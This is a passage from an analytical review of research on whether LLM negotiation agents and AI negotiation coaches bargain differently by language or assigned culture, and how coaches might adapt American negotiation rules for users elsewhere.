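| Ultimatum: first offer | 43.31 | 43.20 | 45.08 | 37.96 |
| Ultimatum: acceptance rate | 93.1% | 84.4% | 88.3% | 86.7% |
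| Buy-sell: seller's profit, out of 20 | 7.12 | 7.93 | 8.22 | 8.17 |
| Exchange: resources traded | 16.05 | 18.77 | 18.70 | 18.59 |

First offers in the ultimatum game were significantly lower in Punjabi than in English, and acceptance was significantly lower in Gujarati and Punjabi. The differences in buy-sell profits were not significant.

Despite the low acceptance rates, almost as many games may have ended in a deal. A rejection leaves both players with nothing, so if the pool was 100 units, as in the paper's example, the players' combined average payoff shouldn't be higher than the acceptance rate. But in Punjabi the combined payoff was 96.7, ten points above the acceptance rate and close to the 98.3 in English. The first player may sometimes have accepted a counteroffer, which wouldn't count as an acceptance by the second. In that case the Punjabi games had more back-and-forth but almost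 as many deals as the English ones.

The design also changed more than the language. For the Indian languages, Sinha and colleagues added a line to the English prompt telling each agent "You speak and bargain only in" the given language, followed by "Negotiate accordingly." The English baseline had no such line. A model could take "accordingly" as a request to act out its idea of a Punjabi bargainer. Adding the same line to the baseline, with "English" as the language, would have been an easy control.

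They did test the wording of the line by replaying the ultimatum game with two paraphrases and with a version written in the target language. Acceptance was lower in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English every time, so that difference doesn't depend on one particular phrasing. Other results were less stable:

- Punjabi acceptance fell from 86.7% with the original line to between 68.9% and 75.8% with the others, while English stayed between 91.9% and 93.3%. Sinha and colleagues call such changes modest, but the largest is nearly three times the original gap between Punjabi and English.
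- The low Punjabi first offer was no longer significantly different from the English one in two of the three replays.
- Games in the Indian languages were longer than in English with the original line. With the line in the target language, they were shorter.

In price haggling, the choice of model mattered far more than the language. In English, GPT-4o as the seller took between 19.1 and 20 of the 20 points available, while GPT-3.5 took less than one. Changing the language moved the average by at most 1.1 points. In Gujarati, GPT-3.5 sold below its own minimum on average, which looks like a failure to follow instructions rather than a Gujarati custom.

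Sinha and colleagues conclude that using Hindi, Punjabi or Gujarati makes competitive bargaining less stable and cooperative bargaining richer. Only the ultimatum game supports the first claim. In the buy-sell game, agents reached agreement slightly more often in all three languages. The second claim is also doubtful. The agents traded more in these languages in the exchange game, but produced no joint gains by the study's measure. It adds up each player's resources, and trading only moves resources between players, so their combined payoff is 60 in every language.

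All four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku) date from 2024 or earlier. A current model would probably handle Gujarati and Punjabi better, which might shrink the differences caused by poor comprehension, but not necessarily those caused by the instruction.

### Bargaining in Italian and reasoning in English

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they reply, which raises the question of what language they reason in. In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025) had models play three games against copies of themselves in English, German and Italian. In one, the players divide items such as books, hats and balls, which each player values differently. In another, they rearrange objects on two grids until the grids match. In the third, they decide what to keep on a sinking hot-air balloon.

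The scores, out of 100, combine how often a model followed the rules with how good the result was. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 averaged 95 in English, 94 in German and 88 in Italian. Switching reasoning off lowered its scores by about 31 points on average across the three languages, so reasoning affected the score much more than language did. The lower Italian score shows that the model played less well in Italian, but it doesn't indicate an Italian style of bargaining.

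Open-weight models, which anyone can download, almost always reasoned in English, even when negotiating in German or Italian. Claude 4 mostly reasoned in the language of the game. Hakimov and colleagues generalize Claude 4's result to leading commercial models, but it was the only one they could check, because GPT-5 does not reveal its reasoning.

An open-weight agent described as "bargaining in Italian" might read its instructions and write its replies in Italian but plan its concessions in English. If English text carries American bargaining habits, they could shape the plan without showing in the wording of the reply. This is speculation, since these games don't measure American habits, and written reasoning may not capture everything that determines a model's reply. But anyone who tests an agent in another language should also record the language of its reasoning.

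### Why a language effect is not evidence about its speakers

Neither experiment included human negotiators, so the Korean and Punjabi results don't show that Koreans are more accommodating or that Punjabis bargain harder. Both papers warn against such readings.

A language doesn't identify a single culture. Spaniards and Mexicans share a language, but they differed widely in how often they said "no" in Graham and colleagues' recordings. An agent that switches to Spanish can't tell from the language alone which of them to resemble. Punjabi has many speakers in both India and Pakistan, and many people who never took an American negotiation course negotiate in English.

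The text available in a language is also not a fair sample of how its speakers bargain. It includes translated books, television scripts and advice columns, but very few transcripts of real negotiations. Softer refusals in Korean match the usual description of Korea as a face culture, but a model could have learned them either from that description or from real Korean bargaining.

Results from simpler games show that an apparent language effect can easily have another cause. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. They used existing prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. The Arabic and Chinese versions describe the outcomes as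 penalties but then tell the model to maximize its reward, so a model that behaved differently in Arabic might be following a confusing instruction. Han and colleagues kept the flaw to make their results comparable with earlier ones, and they treat the five versions as separate stimuli instead of translations of one.

The effect of a language can also depend on the model. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that cooperation often fell faster in Vietnamese than in English in a game where players contribute to a common pot. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) let agents talk during a prisoner's dilemma and found that the effect of talking varied by model. Talking made Llama 4 Maverick more cooperative in Arabic and mostly more cooperative in English, but less cooperative in Vietnamese. It made GPT-4o slightly less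 cooperative in all three languages. These differences are a reason to doubt that the faster fall in Vietnamese reflects a Vietnamese norm of distrust, though it might, because models that had all learned the norms of Vietnamese speakers should agree more closely.

None of this rules out cultural learning. Kim and Fong's *Culture-Conscious AI for Conflict Resolution Coaching* cites a 2025 article by Jackson Lu, Lesley Luyang Song and Lu Doris Zhang, which found that models show different cultural tendencies depending on the language of the question. These tendencies probably affect negotiation to some degree. Sinha and colleagues also attribute the differences they found to patterns in the training text, though they did not examine that text. But a cultural tendency, a translation error and a misunderstood instruction can all produce the same change in the number of deals.

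### Agents with an assigned culture

Telling an agent which culture it belongs to avoids the translation problem, because everything can stay in English, but the agent may play a caricature. The only way to find out is to compare it with people from that culture.

González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja made such a comparison for six small-scale societies, including the Hadza of Tanzania and the Machiguenga of Peru, in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025). (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) Their software wrote a cultural profile of each society from descriptions it found on the web. They then told GPT-3.5 to answer as a representative member of the society and had it respond to possible divisions of a day's wage, in steps of 10%. It played the ultimatum game and the dictator game. In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other has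 no say.

The agents differed from one another in some of the expected ways. Those representing the Machiguenga and the Tsimané of Bolivia, who cooperate mainly within the family, were more self-interested than those representing the Aché of Paraguay, who share food widely. But the agents consistently rejected more offers in the ultimatum game than real people had.

González Bonorino and colleagues suggest that the profiles may reflect recent changes, such as closer ties to markets, that are missing from the older human data. This is possible, but it could explain away almost any mismatch. They acknowledge that the profiles come mostly from Western writers, with Wikipedia and *National Geographic* among the common sources. The human results for five of the six societies were also published long before GPT-3.5 existed, so the model may have learned them directly. The sixth society, the Yanomami,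 had no human results for comparison. As the researchers say, the ideal test would be to run the agents first and the people afterward.

Nobody seems to have published an equivalent test for haggling over a price. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* builds regional agents from the World Values Survey, but they negotiate over values. Negotiation researchers could borrow the design of *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape* (2026), which compares agents with no cultural information, agents with a cultural profile, and the people who took part in the original experiments. But the profiles use Hofstede's national scores, with an assumed amount of variation around each average, so they would have the same weaknesses as those averages.

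A cultural label might also work as a personality instruction. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), "competitive" or "cunning" sellers got high prices from "altruistic" or "cooperative" buyers, and prices tended to drop when the buyer was aggressive. If a "Japanese" buyer concedes more than an "American" one, the model may be treating "Japanese" as another word for "polite". Comparing the "Japanese" buyer with a buyer whose prompt says only "polite" would help test this.

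Personality instructions can also be unreliable. In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) compared agents with people matched by dispute scenario and personality, and found significant differences in how the two groups expressed personality. Han and colleagues found that, at the smallest payoffs they tested, all five models cooperated more when the prompt described them as selfish than when it described them as cooperative. Assigning a culture in one line of a prompt is likely to have similarly unexpected effects.

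The main designs compare as follows:

| Study | Task | What changed | What else could explain a difference | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eom and Khandwekar | Price of 12 Craigslist items | English or Korean | Translated instructions and the reading of "target" | No |
| Sinha and colleagues | Ultimatum, buy-sell and exchange games | English, Hindi, Punjabi or Gujarati | An extra instruction that English lacked | No |
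| Hakimov and colleagues | Three dialogue games | English, German or Italian | Skill in each language and the language of reasoning | No |
| González Bonorino and colleagues | Ultimatum and dictator games | Assigned society | Western accounts of the society and published results | Yes, with earlier field data |

### What the unchanged opening offers mean

In the Korean experiment, Gemini and Qwen each made almost the same opening offers as buyers in both languages. This result bears directly on the idea of exported American tactics, because it is what one would expect if a model had learned one way of opening and used it everywhere.

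But the setup gave the buyers little reason to differ. They had the same listing price and private target in both languages, and a model that calculates its offer from those two numbers will get the same answer in any language. The experiment also couldn't test the most distinctive American rule, to name a price first, because the seller always did so.

A shared default needn't be American either. In *LLM Rationalis?*, the human negotiators opened near the middle of the bargaining range, at around $230,000, while every AI buyer opened at $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept. González Bonorino and colleagues used ChatGPT without a cultural profile to represent Western behavior, and it was more generous than Westerners typically are. Models may have bargaining habits that don't match any country's, perhaps because companies train them to be agreeable or because of how they handle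 numbers.

Evidence that an agent's default is American would ideally come from a study in which Americans and people from elsewhere make opening offers from the same sheets, the two groups differ, and the agent opens more like the Americans. The Korean study has no human opening offers. Openings also sometimes differ by language, as with the low offers in Punjabi, though that result depended on the wording of the prompt.

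### The missing experiment

To test whether an agent bargains like a Korean when it speaks Korean, researchers could start with two used-car listings, one written by Koreans for a Korean marketplace and one written by Americans for an American marketplace. Several translators would independently translate each listing and its private instructions into the other language. If the agent's behavior varied as much between two Korean translations of the same listing as between Korean and English, translation would be the most likely cause of the difference between languages.

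A test that used local prices would also need a control for the size of the numbers. A car that costs thousands of dollars costs millions of won, and Han and colleagues found that multiplying every payoff by the same number changed how often models cooperated, even though the game stayed the same. An English version with every dollar price multiplied by 1,000 would show how much of a difference came from larger numbers alone.

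The researchers would then separate the language of the instructions from the language of the conversation. Suppose agents reach a deal 50% of the time when both are English and 75% when both are Korean. If English instructions with a Korean conversation give about 75%, the language of the conversation explains the difference, and if they give about 50%, the language of the instructions does. Eom and Khandwekar recommend this step, along with pairing a Korean-speaking buyer with an English-speaking seller to find out whose behavior changes. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for a study of computing costs, assigns the languages of the input, the reasoning and the output separately. A negotiation study could do the same with models that keep to the assigned language.

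Even if conversation language clearly changed how the agent bargained, researchers could not tell whether the change reflected Korean norms until they had Koreans and Americans bargain over the same cars, each in their own language. If the Koreans reached more deals than the Americans because their sellers made larger concessions, the agent's change would look like a cultural norm. If the two groups hardly differed, the change would be an artifact, though it would still cost Korean-speaking sellers money. The human sample would have to be large and varied enough to show how much people differ within each country, since an agent that always behaved like the national average would resemble very few actual Koreans.

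The human part is probably why no one has done this. Eom and Khandwekar's agents needed about three hours of active computing for the entire study, while recruiting and paying a few hundred pairs of human negotiators in two countries would take months.

Some of the human data already exist for related problems. Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *KODIS*, collected thousands of dialogues about a customer-service dispute from people in more than 75 countries. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) shows how to use them. It gave four models the same dispute and sampled the agents' personalities and priorities to match those of the human participants. The same method could also match agents to participants by culture, which the study did not do. For negotiation itself, IÉSEG's *International business negotiation* describes face-to-face simulations with students in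 Qatar, China and the United States, chosen as examples of honor, face and dignity cultures. Running agents through those simulations in Arabic, Chinese and English would be a reasonable first attempt, as long as the results from students at a few prestigious universities were not generalized to their whole countries.

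## Adapting coaches and agents to different settings

Nobody knows yet whether an agent that switches to Korean bargains like a Korean. But schools and companies already have to decide how their coaches and agents should treat people who didn't learn to bargain in the United States. They can keep the American rules as they are, label them as American, or change them for each user, and any of these choices could hurt someone.

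### Three possible harms

A coach could teach people to distrust habits that work well where they live. A buyer in a city where sellers always name the price might learn from ACE that waiting is a mistake, start naming prices first, and come across as pushy. ACE marks such habits as mistakes, and one session changed how people bargained in its trial, but Shea and colleagues recruited only people in the United States, so this harm is untested. A brief search found no trials of AI negotiation coaches with users outside the United States, though some may exist.

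The closest study is a bachelor's thesis from the Netherlands. In *Good Enough to Talk To?* (Forfotă, 2026), 17 aerospace engineering students negotiated a design decision with ChatGPT, which played a teammate for practice rather than a coach. The aim was to agree on a design, not to win. The students found the chatbot easy to use and good for organizing information, but they reported no clear improvement in how they communicate. The thesis had no comparison group and relied only on the students' own impressions, so it can't show whether they became better negotiators.

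An agent could also offend a counterpart or lose its user a deal. In mostly Western experiments, ambitious openings led to fewer deals and less satisfied counterparts, and Brett and Okumura found that American–Japanese pairs reached lower joint gains than all-American or all-Japanese pairs. Kim and Fong describe a 2025 study of taarof, the Iranian system of ritual politeness, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta handled such situations correctly only 34% to 42% of the time. A shopkeeper practicing taarof may refuse payment and expect the customer to insist, so a buying agent that took the refusal literally would insult the seller. Newer models may do better. Agents plausibly lose real deals this way, but these studies don't document a case.

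The third harm would affect a whole market. If many companies use agents built on the same few models, one way of bargaining could spread until everyone has to adopt it. This is untested too. The closest evidence comes from *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, in which agents representing different countries debated contested social questions. When the American and Thai agents held an ordinary debate, the results shifted toward the values of English-speaking countries. However, a shift of opinion in a debate is very different from the spread of bargaining habits through a market.

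### The case for teaching the American rules anyway

Shea and colleagues built ACE because many of the people who most need negotiation seminars have no access to them. They point especially to women and minorities, citing research suggesting that these groups are less used to advocating for themselves, which contributes to lower starting salaries and fewer promotions. Software could reach far more of these people than seminars do.

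The research on promotion concerns a specific gap between East Asians and South Asians, not whether assertive people get ahead in general. In 2020, Jackson Lu, Richard Nisbett and ACE's co-creator Michael Morris asked why East Asians are underrepresented among leaders of American organizations when South Asians are not. A general prejudice against Asians should hold back both groups. In 2022 they linked East Asians' underperformance in US law and business schools to low assertiveness. Lu and Michelle Zhao have since run a field experiment on debate training as a remedy.

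Someone who is about to negotiate pay with an American employer has good reason to learn what that employer expects, even if the style feels rude. Colleagues who grew up with those expectations never had to study them. If a coach softened its advice to be culturally sensitive to an East Asian user, it would withhold the training that this research recommends. People who want coaches to adapt to culture need to address this objection.

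The access argument also has gaps. Another study that Shea and colleagues cite, by Emily Amanatullah and Morris, found that women's fear of backlash explained gender differences in assertive negotiating, and that the differences shrank when women negotiated for someone else. So some women may hold back because they expect people to punish them for pushing, not because nobody taught them how. If these women are right, a coach that just tells them to be firmer could make things worse.

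ACE's trial doesn't show whether ACE helps the people it is meant for. About 52% of the participants were women and 60% were white, but the published results are averages for each condition, not broken down by gender or race. All the participants were native English speakers, which leaves out many immigrants. Duddu and colleagues similarly criticize research on AI coaching for mostly testing whether a coach works on average. The promotion research is about speaking up at work, so it doesn't show that opening at 90% of a target price helps anyone's career.

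An experiment in Zambia with human teachers provides much better evidence that negotiation training can help people who lack it. Ashraf, Bau and colleagues (2025), in *Ten Years of Relational Power*, followed up the 2013 experiment, which involved eighth-grade girls in 29 primary schools in Lusaka. One group of 801 girls attended six two-hour sessions that adapted *Getting to Yes* and other standard texts. Another 785 spent the same amount of time with the same facilitators but weren't taught to negotiate, and 780 served as a control group.

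Ten years later, the negotiation group had 0.23 more years of education than the control group and was 5.4 percentage points more likely to have graduated from college. The girls who met without negotiation lessons made similar gains in secondary school, so the lessons may not have caused those gains. But only the negotiation group had significantly less traditional attitudes about gender. The researchers found no effect on employment or income, though most participants were still in their mid-twenties. They reached only 54% of the original girls and had not set out their analysis in advance.

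These lessons were American in origin, but the team adapted them for Zambia. According to the International Growth Centre's *Negotiating a better future*, the team developed the curriculum with local partners, piloted it in Zambia for two years, and had Zambian women teach it. The girls learned to identify their own interests and then the other person's, look for common ground, build an agreement, and walk away when no agreement could help both sides. This is a good sign for the more general parts of American negotiation teaching, but it provides little evidence about ACE's price rules, which the girls weren't learning. The experiment also had no group that took an unadapted course, so we don't know how much the two years of piloting added.

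### Labeling the rules, and asking about the deal

A coach can teach the American code without presenting it as correct everywhere. ACE told the Honda buyer that research favors speaking first. It could instead have written, "American business courses advise buyers to name a price first. This may help when price is the only issue, but most of the studies used Western participants." A user preparing to meet a supplier in Osaka would then know to be careful, and the advice would be just as useful to someone preparing for a job interview in Chicago. The coach could also write "differs from the American advice" instead of marking a mistake.

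Adding a label takes almost no effort, so developers have no good reason to skip it. But the buyer in Osaka can't learn from a label what to do instead, and nobody has tested whether users take notice of one.

To give better advice, the coach has to know more about the deal. Trucey, the coach for workplace negotiations, already works from details such as whether the user and the boss have been on bad terms, whether they have discussed the request before, and how the user is paid. A coach for price bargaining could ask:

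- where the deal will take place
- whether the user will deal with this person again
- which side needs the deal more
- how far sellers there usually come down from their first price

Only the first and last questions have much to do with culture, and a user may be able to answer the last one better than any model can.

Kim and Fong go further and recommend naming each person's culture in the prompt, along with their role and the hierarchy between them. They also want someone from the culture to check the result. This is wise because naming a culture doesn't reliably work. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that doing so generally brought GPT models' survey answers closer to those of people in the named country, but for 19–29% of countries and territories it failed or made the bias worse. Those models are now old, but *Personas Differ from Native-Language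 Generation* (2026) cites research suggesting that simple role-play prompts may not be enough for culturally sensitive emotional support.

### One opening offer under an adjustable rule

ACE requires a buyer who goes first to open at no more than 0.9 × T, where T is the target price. The 0.9 doesn't have to be fixed. Suppose sellers in some market usually open a fraction p above the buyer's target, at (1 + p) × T. If both sides then concede at the same pace, they will meet at the target when the buyer opens equally far below it. The rule becomes:

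O ≤ (1 − p) × T

ACE's 0.9 is the version for p = 10%.

In this illustrative example, all the percentages for p are invented except ACE's implied 10%. A Honda buyer with a target of $11,833 opens at $11,000, the low end of the range that one MBA student named. ACE would flag this offer as too high.

| Setting | Seller opens above the buyer's target by | Highest opening that passes | The $11,000 opening |
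|---|---|---|---|
| Prices barely move | 3% | $11,478 | Low enough |
| ACE's fixed rule | 10% | $10,650 | Too high |
| Long haggling is normal | 40% | $7,100 | Much too high |

The verdict changes when p, the percentage by which sellers usually start above the user's target price, is about 7%. So the coach could replace True or False with, "This opening is low enough if sellers here usually start less than 7% above the price you want." A user who knows the local market can judge whether that condition holds.

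The practice seller would have to change as well. ACE's bot dismisses any offer below $8,000, so a user practicing for long haggling would follow the coach's advice and get refused. Someone would also have to collect real first and final prices to estimate p, since published research has hardly measured them. The formula also handles only the arithmetic, and a seller who pads a price by 40% might still take an offer of $7,100 as an insult.

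A coach could let users turn off rules that don't involve numbers. For example, ACE discourages all apologies, but a user could turn that rule off before talking to a Japanese supplier. The Program on Negotiation describes 2011 experiments by William Maddux and colleagues in which Americans treated an apology as a way of assigning blame, while Japanese participants treated it as a general expression of remorse. However, those apologies were for wrongdoing, not for refusing to pay more.

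### Who marks the mistakes, and what counts as success

Two of ACE's authors checked its labels against each other. A more informative check would have instructors in Lagos, Osaka and São Paulo mark the same transcripts without seeing ACE's labels. Rules they all applied the same way could stay in every version of the coach, while rules they applied differently would need local versions. The instructors would probably agree about overspending but not about the closing.

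A local instructor could replace all the examples fairly quickly, because GPT-4o models its comments on only one or two instructor examples per mistake and learns how to revise a message from three. Collecting local conversations would take longer, but the coach also needs those to recognize how people there open or refuse.

Local instructors, however, may have learned from the same books. Shea and colleagues cite the international student edition of *Essentials of Negotiation*. If instructors abroad teach from it, their labels could reproduce the American rules and make them look locally approved. Some of the labelers should therefore be people who buy and sell for a living and have never taken a negotiation course. Developers should also check whether following a rule gets people better deals.

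"Better" has to mean more than a lower price. ACE's users bargain until they reach an agreement, so they never find out how much it costs to drive a seller away. In the earlier example, an ambitious opening gets the Honda for $12,700 instead of $13,000 but sometimes leaves the buyer with the $13,500 Ford. If three sellers in ten walk out, the average saving is $60, but a score based only on completed Honda deals would still show $300.

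Measuring the counterpart's satisfaction requires a human counterpart, and *Brave new procurement deals* shows that this is feasible. In its three experiments, which examined economic, psychological and relational outcomes, students or professional negotiators played suppliers against a ChatGPT-based buyer. A developer who collects such results should report them separately. Combining them into one score would mean deciding how much money a seller's satisfaction is worth, and people in different places will disagree about that.

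### Data from more than 75 countries

KODIS is one of the few datasets that could help with this work. Hale and colleagues recruited 4,061 participants from over 75 countries and paired them within and across countries. One person plays a buyer who ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and says the wrong one arrived. The other plays the seller, who says the order was correct and that all sales are final. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They can argue about a refund, the two reviews and an apology, and either can walk away after eight messages.

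Participants in KODIS set their own priorities, while those in the Honda exercise are given theirs on a sheet. Before the conversation, each KODIS participant divides 100 points among the issues, and part of their pay depends on how many of those points they win. A buyer who cares more about an apology than about the money can give the apology more points and earn a bonus for getting it. Researchers can then compare what people from different places want and how they try to get it. The scoring is still based on the assumption that people can trade an apology against a refund, which Avruch would dispute.

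Hale and colleagues use the points to estimate how much room a pair has for joint gains:

integrative potential = 1 − cosine similarity of the two sets of points

Cosine similarity measures how closely the two sets match. The potential is 0 if both people put all their points on the same issue, and 1 if they care about entirely different issues, in which case each can have what they want.

KODIS also records cultural differences among people from the same country. Each participant answers 18 questions about dignity, face and honor, so a researcher can compare two Turks who differ in how much they care about honor. Afterward, participants rate the outcome, the process, the relationship and how they feel about themselves, and they guess the other side's priorities. A coach's developer could use these answers to learn which ways of saying no leave people willing to deal with each other again.

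But KODIS covers disputes, not deal-making. People making a deal can usually look for another partner, while the jersey's buyer and seller can't and are already angry. Hale and colleagues cite evidence that anger encourages compromise in deal-making but escalates disputes, so a coach trained on KODIS could give the wrong advice about anger to someone buying a car. The dataset also has no market price to compare opening offers with, so it can't supply p for the adjustable rule. Some participants who couldn't find a human partner in time argued with GPT-4 instead, and anyone studying human habits should exclude those conversations. Access is limited to non-commercial use, so most companies selling a coach can't use the dataset.

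### What the value-survey agents can contribute

The agents that debated social questions were trained on a different kind of data. *A Game-Theoretica Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the published version of that work. According to the earlier version, the researchers trained agents for Iraq, the United States, Russia, Mexico, China, Denmark, Spain and Thailand on about 150,000 question-and-answer pairs made from the World Values Survey. If 30% of Thais chose an answer, about 30% of the Thai agent's training examples for that question reflected it. This keeps some of the disagreement within a country, which a prompt like "answer as a Thai person" doesn't.

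Two agents then propose guidelines on a topic such as family or religion. A formula scores each guideline for how well it fits the agent's original position, how acceptable it is to the other side, and how new it is, with weights of 5, 5 and 2. The process stops when neither agent can find a guideline that raises its score. On the researchers' measure of mutual acceptance, this method averaged 84%, compared with about 40% for two simpler methods, including ordinary debate.

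That measure of acceptance is indirect because it depends on how predictable each agent's text was to the other's model. The published version adds large-scale studies with people and reports that further training on the negotiations reduced cultural distance by 95.53% in the best case.

The framework looks promising for reconciling statements of values, but little of it would transfer directly to a bargaining agent. Its agents have no walk-away price and make no concessions, and no one can infer how a Thai car dealer will open a negotiation from what Thais think about religion. Survey answers can even mislead. In the five-country survey by Metcalf and colleagues, Turks cared least about the relationship, although published guides say they need one before they will negotiate. The framework's training on the full distribution of answers is still worth copying, ideally with records of real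 bargaining instead of opinions.

### When both sides adapt

Even accurate information about a culture can mislead negotiators, because the other side may be adapting too. In a 2009 study, Wendi Adair, Masako Taylor and Catherine Tinsley surveyed American professionals who had negotiated with Japanese counterparts, and Japanese professionals who had negotiated with Americans. According to the Program on Negotiation's *Culture in Negotiation*, both groups adjusted too far. Each expected the other to behave as they would at home, so their approaches clashed, for example over how directly to share information. The study relied on what people remembered, so it doesn't show how much money the confusion cost them.

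AI coaches could make cross-cultural misunderstandings worse by advising both sides to adapt to each other. An American buyer's coach might recommend hinting while a Japanese seller's coach recommends being blunt. Both coaches would be giving sound advice about the other country, but the buyer and seller could still misunderstand each other because each has switched to the other's usual style. A coach should at least ask whether the counterpart often deals with foreigners.

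Sujin Lee, Adair and Seong-Jee Seo had 160 North American and East Asian students in the United States and Canada negotiate the sale of a new car. The Program on Negotiation reports that participants who read about the other side's culture and bargaining norms claimed more value than those who thought about the other side's alternatives to a deal. They didn't create more joint gains, perhaps because focusing on stereotypes made them more competitive. When both sides took the other's cultural perspective, the East Asians claimed more. So a coach that briefed both parties on each other's culture might shift money from one to the other without increasing their joint gains.

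How much adaptation people like also varies. In *When in Rome?*, Francis (1991) had Americans read about Japanese businesspeople who adapted to American ways. The Americans preferred those who adapted moderately to those who adapted a lot or not at all. This pattern didn't appear when the businesspeople were Korean. In *The Effects of Cultural Adaptation on Business Relationships*, Pornpitakpan (1999) studied how 145 Thai and 101 Japanese professionals responded to Americans who adapted to them. The Thais liked the Americans more the more they adapted, while among the Japanese the benefit leveled off after moderate adaptation. The advice to "meet them halfway" therefore fit only one of the four pairings well. These studies mainly measured how much people liked the adapter, not whether adapting led to a good deal.

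A coach might do better to teach users to notice what the other person is doing. In *The Culturally Intelligent Negotiator*, Imai (2007) studied 62 pairs of American and East Asian negotiators and found that cultural intelligence, the ability to make sense of unfamiliar settings and adapt, predicted more integrative bargaining. This is only a correlation, and capable people may be good at both. Morris has worked on how to teach something similar. Mor, Morris and Joh (2013) propose that people who reflect on their own cultural assumptions work better across cultures partly because they consider the other person's cultural perspective. ACE, which Morris helped create, has no exercise of this kind.

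### Guessing a culture from a name or a language

Asking users about their counterpart takes effort, so developers may want the agent to infer the counterpart's background from a name or language. Each step of that inference adds errors. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) reviews systems that predict nationality from names. One trained on 57 million contact lists had an F1 score of 0.795 across 39 nationalities, and another reached 93.1% accuracy at recognizing names from different cultures.

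Suppose an agent used the better system, correctly identified Indian sellers 93.1% of the time, and then assumed that they wanted a contract more than a relationship. In the survey by Metcalf and colleagues, this was the most common preference among Indians, but only 39% held it. The agent would be right about both nationality and preference only about 36% of the time. Identifying every Indian seller correctly would raise this to just 39%, because most of the error comes from assuming that a seller shares the most common preference among Indians.

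A language is no better as a clue, because people who bargain as differently as Spaniards and Mexicans can share one.

Models can still stereotype users by name after nationality is deleted from their profiles. *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) found that replacing a stated nationality with a typical name reduced models' stereotyped errors but didn't eliminate them. Models may also ignore what people say about themselves. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), the model OLMo often mentioned books and health risks associated with Black people to users who had said they belonged to another group. Llama offered "budget-friendly" options to users of low socioeconomic status and "high-end" ones to wealthier users. A negotiation coach that did the same might recommend a low maximum price to someone with plenty of money. If a selling agent set higher opening prices for buyers whose names it associated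 with haggling, it would in effect be charging by ethnicity.

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how profiles affect seven models. They asked each model to predict 1,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey, first with no information about the person and then with a profile of details such as age, education and continent. They also checked how often the model's answers were closer to the average of the person's group than the person's real answers were. Another member of the same group would be closer about half the time.

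Five of the seven models matched people's values better when given profiles. But in 80.8% of cases, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the group average than the real person's were. Its match with the real answers rose only from 0.584 to 0.613, where 1 would be perfect. Qwen2.5-7B's answers shifted toward the group average for 69.4% of people, and it predicted people's answers less well than it had without profiles. So an adapted coach could look more accurate on average while stereotyping its users more.

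Giving the models a conversation with the person instead of a profile reduced the pull, which fell to 32.4% for GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.1 also matched people's real answers slightly less well than it had with no information at all, so the conversation reduced stereotyping without helping the model predict individuals' answers. The GPT-5.1 result is harder to interpret because GPT-5 simulated the users in these conversations, though the pull also weakened in three of the four models that Zhong and colleagues tested on real conversations. The simulated conversations were about careers and investments, not bargaining.

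During a negotiation, the other side's offers give an agent better evidence than a name or a profile. When the rug seller in Adam Galinsky's story came down from $10,000 to $5,000, that move revealed more about the padding in the price than the seller's nationality could have. An agent could start with whatever the user knows about the market and revise its estimate of p after each concession, without guessing where the seller comes from.
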